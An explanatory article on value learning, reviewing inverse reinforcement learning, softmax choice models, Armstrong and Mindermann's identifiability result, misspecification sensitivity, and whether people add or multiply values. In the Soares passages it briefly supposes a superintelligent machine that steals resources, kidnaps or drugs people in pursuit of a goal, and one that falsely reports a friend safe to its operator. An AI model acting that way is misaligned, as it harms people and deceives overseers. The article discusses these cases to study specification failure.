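# Inferring human preferences from choices, and whether values add or multiply

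## Learning values from behaviour, and two rules for combining them

Value learning is the problem of getting a machine to find out what people want and act on it. Most of the evidence is behaviour, such as what people choose, what they avoid, and which of two answers they mark as better. A choice shows which option a person took, but not how they weighed the things that made it attractive. An observer who guesses wrongly about that weighing will infer the wrong preferences, however many choices they see.

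The two main guesses about how people combine values are that they add them or that they multiply them. Someone comparing flats might give each one points for light and points for a short commute, then add them up. Someone pricing a lottery ticket might multiply the prize by the chance of winning it. Psychologists and neuroscientists have looked for both rules in people and animals, and engineers build one or the other into machines, sometimes without saying so.

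### Why learn values at all

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, started from I. J. Good's prediction that very intelligent machines would repeatedly improve themselves, after which the fate of human values would depend on the machines' goals. The usual way to give a machine a goal was reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Dewey objected that humans want something other than reward maximization from the agent, so its goal would often conflict with theirs. He instead proposed "value learners", agents that are meant to maximize a utility function they do not know at first. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. The agents can learn this function if their designers specify what counts as evidence about it.

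LessWrong, a discussion forum, quotes the central passage in its entry on value learning. The agent holds a pool of possible utility functions, assigns each a probability based on its interactions so far, and rates an action by its probability-weighted average over the pool. Suppose a household robot gives 70% probability to the owner scoring tea at 1 and coffee at 0.8, and 30% to the owner scoring tea at 0 and coffee at 1. Tea averages 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and coffee averages 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.86. The robot brings coffee, although tea is more likely to be the owner's favourite. This comparison assumes that a score of 1 means the same in both utility functions, which is also an assumption about the owner. The method then depends on Dewey's proviso, because somebody has to tell the robot what an observation, such as an empty teacup, is evidence of.

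The alternative to learning values from behaviour is to write them down, and Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, gave the fullest early case against doing so. His example is a superintelligent machine given the task of curing cancer. Nothing in the task rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. Even if the machine understood what its makers meant, it would also have to be built to pursue it. People, for example, understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway.

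The makers could try to write a better goal. In 2001, Bill Hibbard suggested that designers train a simple system to recognize happy faces and voices, then build an intelligent one to bring about as many of them as possible. Soares replied that such a machine would make enormous numbers of cheap animatronic figures that set off the recognizer. Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw. Soares pictures the possibilities as a space with three axes: how many human-shaped things look happy, how big they are on average, and how much they matter morally. Almost all human experience lies in one corner of that space, where the happy-looking things are about two metres tall and matter a great deal, so people don't think to mention size or moral worth. But the count is highest for tiny figures of no moral worth, so a goal that covers only the count leads to them. Patching the goal does little good. If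 it requires real humans, the machine's best plan is to drug them, and if it also forbids drugs, the next best is to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains.

This rests on a thesis that Soares takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and assumes without argument, that human values are complex and fragile. They are fragile in that failure along one dimension, such as too little respect for freedom, could destroy nearly all of the value. Soares does not put it this way, but a product behaves like this, because one factor close to zero pulls the whole product towards zero, whereas a zero in a sum removes only one term.

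Learning looked more promising because it had worked elsewhere. Soares points out that writing a rule by hand for recognizing cats in video is difficult or impossible, yet programmers can train a system to recognize them from labelled examples. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, compares value learning to the way children pick up values as they grow. Soares also warns that a system can learn the wrong thing. He retells an old parable about a program that learned to spot tanks hidden among trees. It did well in tests but failed on new pictures, because every tank photograph came from a cloudy day and the program had learned to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Similarly, a value learner that has seen happy people rated highly and suffering people rated poorly might come to value anything human-shaped that says it is happy. The designers no longer have to list what matters,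 but they still choose the examples and the assumptions the machine uses to interpret them.

### Preferences, utilities and rewards

In economics, a preference is a ranking of two options. A person prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent. This definition deliberately leaves out the person's reasons. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, calls this treating preferences as black boxes, and he thinks human values need a richer definition. Preferences that economists infer directly from choices are called revealed preferences.

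A utility function represents rankings as numbers. Several theorems give conditions under which this is possible, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best known in 1944. If someone's preferences among gambles obey a few consistency axioms, such as preferring A to C whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, then there is a utility function such that the person always ranks gambles by expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its utility. The theorem describes only the pattern of choices, so experiments are needed to find out whether people do this multiplication in their heads.

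A reward function does the same job for an agent that acts step by step. It assigns a number to each state of the world, or to each state-action pair, and the agent tries to maximise the sum over time. Reinforcement learning uses a reward function to find good behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, leave "optimal" out of their definition.

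The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of an expert who demonstrates routes through a city. A program could copy the turns. An inverse reinforcement learner instead looks for a reward function under which those routes score highest, perhaps one based on travel time and tolls, and can then plan a trip that the expert never drove. The textbook also warns that several reward functions may fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any route. The reward function is even harder to infer when people plan badly.

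### The softmax choice rule

Ng and Russell assumed an expert who always does the best thing. Ordinary people waver, and may take the apple on Monday and the pear on Tuesday with nothing changed in between. So most methods assume that better options are chosen more often, but not always. The standard version is the softmax choice rule, under which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value:

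P(option) = exp(value of the option / T) ÷ the sum of exp(value / T) over all the options

T is the temperature. If two options have values 2 and 1 and the temperature is 1, the exponentials are about 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 10.11, so the person picks the better option about 73% of the time. That share rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 62% at 2. The person almost always picks the better option when the temperature is close to zero, and picks it only about half the time when the temperature is very high.

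Only the gap between the values matters, so options worth 102 and 101 also split 73 to 27. The formula divides this gap by the temperature, so a steady chooser with mild preferences can have the same choice probabilities as an erratic one with strong preferences. Softmax also implies that adding an option never changes the odds between the existing ones, which experimenters have argued over. For example, adding a third option worth 0 to options worth 2 and 1 makes the shares 67%, 24% and 9%, but the odds of the first over the second are still 2.72 to 1.

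*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the rule Boltzmann rationality, after the distribution in physics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also gives the names "multinomial logit" and, for choices between two options, "Bradley–Terry". The rule is still the standard model of human choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers adjust a language model to people's comparisons of its answers. There, the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another is a logistic (S-shaped) function of β times the difference between the answers' rewards, where β is a constant equal to 1 divided by the temperature.

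Developers usually fix β once for all raters and all questions. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object that this treats every human error as random noise, when some errors are systematic. They had a language model judge how likely each comparison was to reflect a cognitive bias, and lowered β for the likely ones so that they counted for less. When the biased answer won three out of four training comparisons, models trained this way chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without the adjustment. But the researchers constructed those comparisons from question sets with known answers, so the method has not yet been tested with real raters, whose biases aren't labelled.

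### Adding, multiplying, and what an observer has to assume

Softmax begins with a value for each option and ends with a choice. Where the value comes from is a separate matter. Options have attributes, features that bear on their value such as size, taste or probability, and somehow these merge into one number. Under the additive rule the value is a weighted sum of the attributes:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

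Under the multiplicative rule it is a product:

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

The most common product is utility times probability, V = u × p, for a ticket that pays one prize or nothing (with the utility of nothing set at zero). A ticket with several possible prizes has an expected utility of p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …, which uses both rules, multiplying within each outcome and then adding across outcomes. Because log(u × p) = log u + log p, a product of positive attributes ranks options in the same order as the sum of the attributes' logarithms. A dispute over adding or multiplying is therefore always about particular quantities on particular scales, such as whether people add the prize itself to the chance of winning it.

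Inverse reinforcement learning leans towards sums from the start. Rewards add up over time, and one of Ng and Russell's three algorithms, for problems with too many states to list, approximates the reward function linearly, as a weighted sum of features. (A designer who suspects a product can enter the product as one of the features, but has to suspect it first.)

An observer inferring preferences from choices therefore needs one assumption about what the options offered and another about how the person combined those things. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) builds the first assumption into a general scheme for learning rewards. The scheme includes a set of options the person could have chosen and a "grounding function" that maps each option to what it corresponds to in the world. A softmax rule then links the reward to the choice.

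The assumption about how people combine values matters even when their choices are perfectly clear. Suppose a person turns down ticket A, a 50% chance of £40, for ticket B, a 90% chance of £10. Two different explanations fit this choice. An observer who assumes the person multiplies value by probability infers that 0.9 × u(£10) is greater than 0.5 × u(£40), so £40 is worth less than 1.8 times as much to this person as £10. Extra money seems to lose its appeal quickly for them. An observer who assumes the person adds, with one weight for pounds and another for probability, infers that going from no chance to certainty counts for more than 75 times as much as a pound, which suggests that the person likes to be safe.

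If both chances are cut to a tenth, the choice is between a 5% chance of £40 and a 9% chance of £10. The first observer must predict the small prize again, because the ratio between the chances has not changed. The second, with a weight of (say) 100 on probability and 1 on pounds, scores the tickets at 40 + 5 = 45 and 10 + 9 = 19, and predicts a switch to the big prize. If the two observers were machines buying tickets for this person, one of them would now buy the wrong ticket.

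A person's mistaken belief about what the options offered distorts the inference just as much. The person may have misheard and thought ticket A had a 20% chance of winning. To someone who values money in proportion to its amount, A would then be worth 8 and B would be worth 9, so choosing B reveals no special feeling about money or safety. Soares gives a grimmer example, in which an operator's friend has to go into hiding. The machine can either take the friend to safety or abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and spend the savings on the operator, and in both cases it reports that the friend is safe. An operator who trusts the report may prefer the second option, and an observer who knows the facts but not the operator's beliefs would conclude that the operator cares little for the friend.

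Better data cannot make up for a bad choice rule. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if softmax cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, nobody can use it to infer the correct reward from behaviour alone. Laboratory experiments in which the researcher sets the prizes and the odds are therefore useful, because they are among the few settings where anyone can check the rule separately from the preferences.

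### What alignment research means by "values"

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) looked for these assumptions in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act reliably in line with human values. They gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite any of four much-cited papers on training language models and other agents with human feedback, and kept the 94 that dealt substantially with value alignment. At least two annotators assessed each paper using a list of thirteen questions.

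They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values. Even so, 90% treated values as measurable, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% relied on maximizing utility in some form. Only 9% based values on principles.

Annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences or as principles, but only 75% of the time on whether it defined values at all. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.22 for the second question (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), so the 79% is a rough figure. The sample also skews the result, because papers that cite the founding work on human feedback are likely to be about preferences. The review is good evidence about the large tradition of research on human feedback, and weaker evidence about alignment research as a whole.

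Smart and colleagues trace the habit to the economists' theory of revealed preference and build on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, whose objection goes beyond missing definitions. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and some of those values may not trade off against one another on any common scale. If so, a single utility number leaves something out, whether values are added or multiplied. Even if a single number is enough, the usual data are a concern. A rater who marks one answer as better than another has already combined accuracy and tone by some rule, and the training formula uses only the final judgment.

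## Inferring the preferences of people who plan badly

Softmax treats people's mistakes as random. But a smoker who wants to quit and still smokes every day makes the same mistake each time. An observer who assumes that mistakes are random will conclude that the smoker prefers to smoke, and will become more certain of this with more data. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) tried to solve this problem in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* by giving the observer a more detailed model of the mistakes people make.

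### Running a flawed planner backwards

A planner is a procedure that turns preferences into actions. Evans and colleagues wrote one that can go wrong in two ways, then used it to work backwards from actions to the preferences that could have produced them.

The planner can model an agent with false beliefs. It assigns a probability to each way the world might be, such as an 85% chance that a noodle shop is open. It updates these probabilities when the agent sees something new, and uses them to average over the possibilities when it plans.

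The agent can also discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its utility, where k sets how impatient the agent is. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so the agent would rather have $100 now. But $100 in 30 days counts as $3.23 and $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44, so the same agent plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, it takes the $100 instead. Evans and colleagues call an agent "Naive" if it fails to foresee such reversals and "Sophisticated" if it foresees them.

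Both kinds of agent rate an action in the same way:

value of an action = utility now ÷ (1 + k × delay) + expected value of what follows

The delay grows by one with each step the agent imagines. When a Naive agent predicts its own later choices, it keeps this running delay, as if its present view of the future would last. A Sophisticated agent resets the delay to zero, because it will be zero when the moment comes. The agent then picks an action by softmax. (This planner both multiplies and adds, since the discount multiplies each utility and the results add up over time.)

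To infer preferences from choices, the observer considers many possible agents. Each has its own utilities, beliefs, impatience and amount of random noise, and either doesn't discount or discounts in the Naive or Sophisticated way. The observer calculates how likely each one would have been to take the steps the real agent took, then uses Bayes' rule to turn these likelihoods into probabilities, starting from a prior that is uniform over a bounded range for each setting. Evans and colleagues divided the ranges into a grid and had a program check every combination.

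The main example is a walk through a small town. Alice sets off towards a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, D2. When she reaches D2, she goes in, although another branch, D1, was slightly closer to her starting point.

Here is an example of the inference with invented numbers. Let k = 1, and let a doughnut be worth 10 on arrival and −6 one step later, for a total of 4. The café is worth 2 on arrival and 10 one step later, for a total of 12. D1 is three steps from the start, D2 is four and the café is six. At the start, D1 is worth 10/4 − 6/5 = 1.30 to Alice and the café is worth 2/7 + 10/8 = 1.54, so she heads for the café. Three steps later, D2 is one step away and the café is three. The doughnut is then worth 10/2 − 6/3 = 3 and the café 2/4 + 10/5 = 2.5, so she gives in.

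Suppose an observer knows all of this except the café's later utility, x. Alice would only have set off for the café if 2/7 + x/8 was more than 1.30, so x is above 8.1. She would only have given in if 2/4 + x/5 was less than 3, so x is below 12.5. The café's total utility is therefore between about 10 and 14.5, well above the doughnut's 4, even though Alice ate a doughnut. An observer who didn't account for temptation would have to treat her walk as noise, because a person who wanted a doughnut would have gone to D1 and a person who wanted the café would have kept walking.

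Beth has the same tastes but is Sophisticated. She knows she would end up in D2 if she took Alice's route, so she compares D1 with a seven-step detour to the café. She values D1 at 1.30 and the detour at 2/8 + 10/9 = 1.36, so she takes the detour. An observer could also explain her walk differently. If she passes a noodle shop that turns out to be closed, she may have wanted noodles and settled for the café. The observer can't tell from one walk which explanation is right, so the method keeps both and gives each a probability.

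### Comparing the model with people

Alice and Beth have no real preferences to check the answers against, so Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same walks. They reasoned that people are good at understanding each other in simple, familiar situations.

In one experiment, 120 people rated possible explanations for a walk after being told that the walker had accurate information and seeing two earlier walks that suggested a liking for the café. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. In another experiment, people got neither hint and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. Temptation was then a less common explanation than false beliefs, such as not knowing that D1 was open, or plain preferences, such as liking D2's doughnuts better. For both walks, the model's top three explanations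 were the same as people's. Temptation ranked lower in the model because it explains the walks only if the utilities fall in a narrow range, as x had to in the example above.

The last experiment is the most relevant to preferences. Fifty people saw three walks by the same person, who ate at the doughnut shop twice and took Beth's detour to the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, and 54% of the participants thought so too. Evans and colleagues give a margin of 7 points on the 54%, but for 50 people that is about one standard error, so the experiment can't show that most people would choose the café. It does show that many people don't just count meals, since counting would have led them to pick the doughnut shop.

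The match with human judges is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the inferred preferences are right, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard among their priorities. The set of possible agents also helped the observer a lot, because all of them were trying to get what they wanted, with varying success.

### Behaviour fixes only a pair

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair of a planner and a reward function. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Applying it to the reward function produces the person's behaviour, so an observer who sees only the behaviour has to infer both the planner and the reward function from it.

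Suppose a person always chooses cake over fruit. At least three pairs fit.

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Cake |
| Picks cake whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Cake |

The top row describes a person who loves cake and plans perfectly, and the middle row describes one who hates cake but plans so badly that they get it every time. A machine that acted on the middle row's description would try to help by taking the cake away.

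Adding more foods to the menu doesn't separate the top two rows, because whatever scores highest under a reward R scores lowest under −R. Inconsistent choices don't separate them either, because the softmax formula depends only on value divided by temperature, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged.

In general, every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner like the one in the bottom row, which ignores the rewards and simply produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more data wouldn't help. They compare the result to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. Using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, they also show that if a machine can't narrow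 down a person's reward function, then whatever it does on that person's behalf, there is some reward function under which it falls short by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Why simplicity does not help

When many theories fit the data, the usual advice is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. A programmer can turn the top row of the table into the middle one by inserting two minus signs. A real person's planner would be a very long program, so two minus signs would add almost nothing to the length. Which of the two pairs carries the extra minus signs may also depend on the programming language.

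A preference for simplicity may even favour absurd pairs of planner and reward function. Any pair has to reproduce all of the person's behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A pair like the one in the bottom row gets very close to that minimum, because its planner is just a record of the behaviour and its rewards are all zero. In another simple pair, the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, so nothing the person has done counts as a mistake.

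A sensible account of someone needs more information than that. Anchoring, for example, is a bias in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account would have to include how much stronger. They conclude that the sensible pair is probably more complex than the silly ones.

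They can't prove this part, and they label it a conjecture. Their evidence is that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, that individuals contradict themselves about it, and that in thousands of years of trying, nobody has found a simple recipe for separating wants from mistakes. Someone might still find one, but the problem with the minus signs would remain because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. Measuring simplicity by a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either, since the silly pairs can run about as fast as the behaviour they copy.

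### Adding assumptions about people

People manage to work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. A machine would also need some normative assumptions to work out what people want.

The weakest useful assumption is that people are not perversely bad at getting what they want. It rules out the middle row, and hardly anyone would object to it. Evans and colleagues build it in without comment. Their noise setting ranges from random choice to perfect maximization, so it excludes choices that are worse than random. But the assumption doesn't settle ordinary cases, such as whether a smoker enjoys smoking or is giving in to temptation. Both kinds of smoker are trying to get what they want, and an observer needs a much more specific assumption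 to tell them apart.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention that one way researchers have tried to get better assumptions is to add detail to the planner by hand, as Evans and colleagues did. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that the right detail matters a great deal. They simulated people with various kinds of irrationality and compared an observer who knew the kind with one who always assumed softmax. The wrong assumption damaged the inference far more than the irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see the better one further away. The softmax observer concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

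The other way is to learn the planner from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 with demonstrations from several similar tasks, and concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. The Armstrong–Mindermann result gives reason to expect this difficulty.

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of social preferences, reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that a model with more parameters than usual can recover the values behind a choice in fine detail from the choice itself. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the earlier step of settling how utility leads to choice. Once the researcher has done that, a richer utility function can separate generous people from fair-minded ones.

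### Looking for other kinds of evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann use an example from poker to suggest one way to infer preferences from more than behaviour. A different Alice holds a very strong hand, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let her opponent Bob beat her. But Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls, so she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may be calling because she wants money and trusts the odds, or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and trusts his confident manner. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

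If Alice were a computer program, an observer could infer what she wants by reading her code. She wants money if the code estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above half. She wants Bob if the code estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below half. This works only if the observer knows what the program's variables stand for. For a human Alice, somebody would first have to work out which activity in her brain stands for "chance of winning", and that requires its own assumptions.

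Asking people for their reasons is easier. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) uses a survey in which 1,376 people helped a Dutch municipality plan its energy policy. They divided 100 points among six options, and 876 of them explained at least one of their choices in writing. Someone who backs solar panels might care about sustainability or about saving money, and the points alone don't show which. When the points and the written reasons pointed to different values, some of the researchers' methods prioritised the reasons. Dealing with these conflicts brought the estimates closer to the judgements of human evaluators. The researchers also tried choosing which participants to question first based on how much their points and reasons disagreed, but this was not much better than standard ways of choosing.

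Reasons are clearly useful evidence, but the theorem still applies to them because writing down a reason is also behaviour. An observer has to assume that people mostly mean what they write and know why they chose, and the human evaluators presumably assumed this too.

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) uses a person's other values as evidence of what they want. In his first example, Ben takes a can of anchovies off a shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If the observer knows that Ben hates anchovies, the second explanation becomes more likely.

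De Font-Reaulx thinks a further problem would remain even if a machine read every action correctly, because people care about many things they never get a chance to act on, such as not having a scorpion in the bedroom. His solution is to treat most values as means to other values. Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want flu, and an observer who knows one of these facts can infer the other. In his formula, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to the chances of other things the person cares about. If flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 15% to 5%, being vaccinated is worth 0.10 × 100 = 10 to her. Standard inverse reinforcement learning might record vaccination as something Miriam finds rewarding in itself and miss her wish to avoid flu.

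The proposal would let a machine infer much more from each value it learns, although de Font-Reaulx doesn't test it on data. The machine still needs a starting point, because if every intrinsic value in his formula changes sign, every other value does too, and the values remain just as consistent with one another. Only his assumption that people act to get what they value rules out the possibility that Miriam wants to catch flu but is very bad at it. He also leaves open what a machine should do for a person who smokes because they wrongly believe smoking is harmless.

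### How much a slightly wrong model matters

Any planner the observer settles on will be wrong in some way, perhaps because it adds the value of a prize to the chance of winning it when the person multiplies them. The question is whether a small error in the planner leads to a small error in the inferred reward.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, a tiny difference between a real person and the model of that person can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. The proof uses an imaginary person who behaves almost exactly like the model, except that the probability of their actions spikes at the ones the observer happened to record. The paper also gives some reason for optimism, since a real person's behavior is unlikely to spike at exactly those actions.

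For better-behaved cases, they prove that the average squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's. The main condition is strong log-concavity, a kind of smoothness. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla more likely again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

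They then ran simulations. In small grid worlds, a simulated person could walk past pools of lava to a distant goal or stop at a nearer, smaller reward. Some of these people underestimated the chance of slipping, and others were short-sighted. In a video game about landing a spacecraft, the observer had to infer where the player was trying to land. Ten real people also played the game, and they tended to crash because they didn't allow for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players. The inferred landing spot got steadily more accurate as they moved the observer's model of the player from near-perfect play towards the imitation.

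These tests are easier than the real problem. The observer had to infer only one number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, and each improvement to the model of the human player moved it straight towards the correct model. A researcher who fixes one bias in a model but overlooks another may not move it straight towards the correct one.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion, partly because they measure errors differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between the numbers that describe two rewards. By that measure, a reward is far from a copy of itself multiplied by 100, although both rank every course of action the same way, and a tiny reward is close to its own negative, although the two rank everything in opposite order. Skalse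 and Abate use a measure that ignores scale and compares the rankings, giving 0 when two rewards agree completely and 1 when one is the negative of the other.

Skalse and Abate prove that, on their measure, no continuous model of behaviour, softmax included, guarantees a small error in the reward even when the error in the observed behaviour is tiny. For example, if two options differ in value by 0.001 and the temperature is 1, the person picks the better one 50.025% of the time. An observer who is off by a twentieth of a percentage point could conclude that the person prefers the other option. Skalse and Abate would count this as the largest possible error, while Hong and colleagues would count it as very small. The person loses almost nothing from one such choice, but a machine that maximizes the inferred reward will pursue it just as hard however weak the original preference was, so the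 losses could add up over many choices.

Skalse and Abate's result about exponential discounting is more troubling. In this standard kind of discounting, each step of delay multiplies a reward by a fixed rate. If the observer has this rate even slightly wrong, the inferred reward can be almost unrelated to the true one. For example, if the rate were 0.91, as the observer thinks, a bonus of 910 points for entering a certain room and a charge of 1,000 points for leaving it one step later would make no difference to behaviour, because 0.91 × 1,000 = 910. The observer therefore can't tell whether the person's reward function contains this arrangement. But if the person's real rate is 0.90, the charge counts as only 900 points on entry, so the arrangement is worth 10 points per visit, which could easily outweigh everything else the person cares about. They prove a similar result for errors about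 how actions affect the world.

Hong and colleagues' optimistic theorem also covers errors in the discount rate, but its guarantee can be so loose that it rules out very little. With four possible actions, rewards of at most 1 and the same rates of 0.90 and 0.91, their formula allows a divergence of up to 8.9 between person and model. The divergence between a person who always takes the same action and a model that picks among the four at random is only 1.4. Skalse and Abate's examples, in turn, can require strange rewards like the one for the room. They accept that an observer who could rule out such rewards in advance might do better, but it is difficult to do that without also ruling out the true reward.

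Observers commonly assume the wrong softmax temperature. This error gives the inferred reward the wrong scale but the right ranking, so it is harmless unless two inferred rewards conflict and someone has to weigh them against each other.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how an observer can infer the reward someone is pursuing while that person is still learning to pursue it well. They consider learners whose average shortfall against a good fixed strategy shrinks to zero over time, and learners whose behaviour converges to softmax. In each setting, they prove guarantees for some inference methods or show that no guarantee is possible. Assuming that people improve is more realistic than assuming they are always nearly perfect, but the observer still has to assume something about how they plan.

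### Language models as observers

Large language models are trained on a great deal of writing about people, so they might already contain a good model of how people choose. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.

The researchers first asked the models to predict people's choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $10. They used 9,831 problems from a collection of about 13,000, each answered by at least 15 people. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule "choose the gamble with the highest expected value", compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with the human choices, and the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, reached 0.64. Without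 step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When GPT-4o was asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were closer to the human choices.

"Rational" here means maximizing expected dollars, so a cautious person who prefers a certain $5 to a 50% chance of $11 counts as irrational, although expected utility theory allows this preference. Some of the gap between 0.94 and 0.48 may therefore reflect people's attitudes to risk rather than poor planning, but it is a prediction error in either case.

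The models are also old now. In a large set of experiments on the biases of language models, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational ones in tasks about beliefs. These experiments tested the models' own decisions, though, and a model could choose like a person and still predict people badly.

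Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. They borrowed an experiment by Jern and colleagues in which people ranked 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for a particular sweet. For example, choosing that sweet over two others is stronger evidence than choosing it when nothing else was on offer. The correlation between GPT-4o's ranking and the human one was 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 when electric shocks replaced them. The human ranking for sweets had a correlation of 0.98 with a model that assumes softmax choice and adds the utilities of the items in each group. Liu and colleagues note that adding utilities may be unrealistic, since someone who already has an ice cream is less likely to want a lollipop.

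People don't choose very rationally, but in this task they interpret other people's choices as if those choices were rational, and the language models do the same. This complicates using human judges as the standard for preference inference, as Evans and colleagues did. Their judges did recognize temptation, perhaps because walking past one doughnut shop and into another visibly suggests a change of mind, while a single choice between bags of sweets gives no such clue. It also complicates Horter and colleagues' plan to have a language model pick out the biased comparisons in training data, since a model that treats people's choices as rational may classify a bias as a preference.

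## A prize and the chance of winning it: why a sum can fail

An observer who knows exactly what someone believes, and how patient they are, can still misread them by assuming the wrong arithmetic. Consider a person who judges a lottery ticket by adding the prize, in hundreds of pounds, to the chance of winning it:

value = prize ÷ 100 + probability

This person, whom we can call the adder, chooses badly on some tickets but often looks sensible. At the same odds they prefer the bigger prize, and for the same prize they prefer the better odds, as someone who multiplied would. For example, a 50% chance of £40 scores 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 and a 50% chance of £60 scores 1.1, so the adder prefers the second.

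### Tickets that the adder misjudges

| Ticket | Adder's score | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| No chance of winning £100 | 1.0 | £0 |
| 50% chance of winning £40 | 0.9 | £20 |
| 10% chance of losing £100 | −0.9 | −£10 |
| 90% chance of losing £100 | −0.1 | −£90 |

The adder would swap a 50% chance of £40 for a 95% chance of £0, because each part of a sum counts on its own. Stewart (2011), in *Information Integration in Risky Choice*, lists several kinds of judgement that sums describe well, including preferences among lunches made up of a sandwich and a drink. A sandwich is still worth having without a drink, but a gamble is worth nothing if either the prize or the chance of winning it is zero. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992), in *A Change-of-Process Theory for Contextual Effects and Preference Reversals*, point out that someone who adds should find a ticket that pays £0 more attractive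 as the chance of "winning" rises.

The adder ranks losses in the wrong direction. It scores a loss of £100 higher as the loss becomes more likely, so it would pay to make the loss happen. Subtracting the probability when the outcome is a loss puts the two losses in the table in the right order, at −1.1 and −1.9, but it gets other choices wrong. An impossible loss of £100 now scores −1.0 and a 90% chance of losing £5 scores −0.95, so the adder would accept a very likely loss of £5 to avoid a loss that can't happen.

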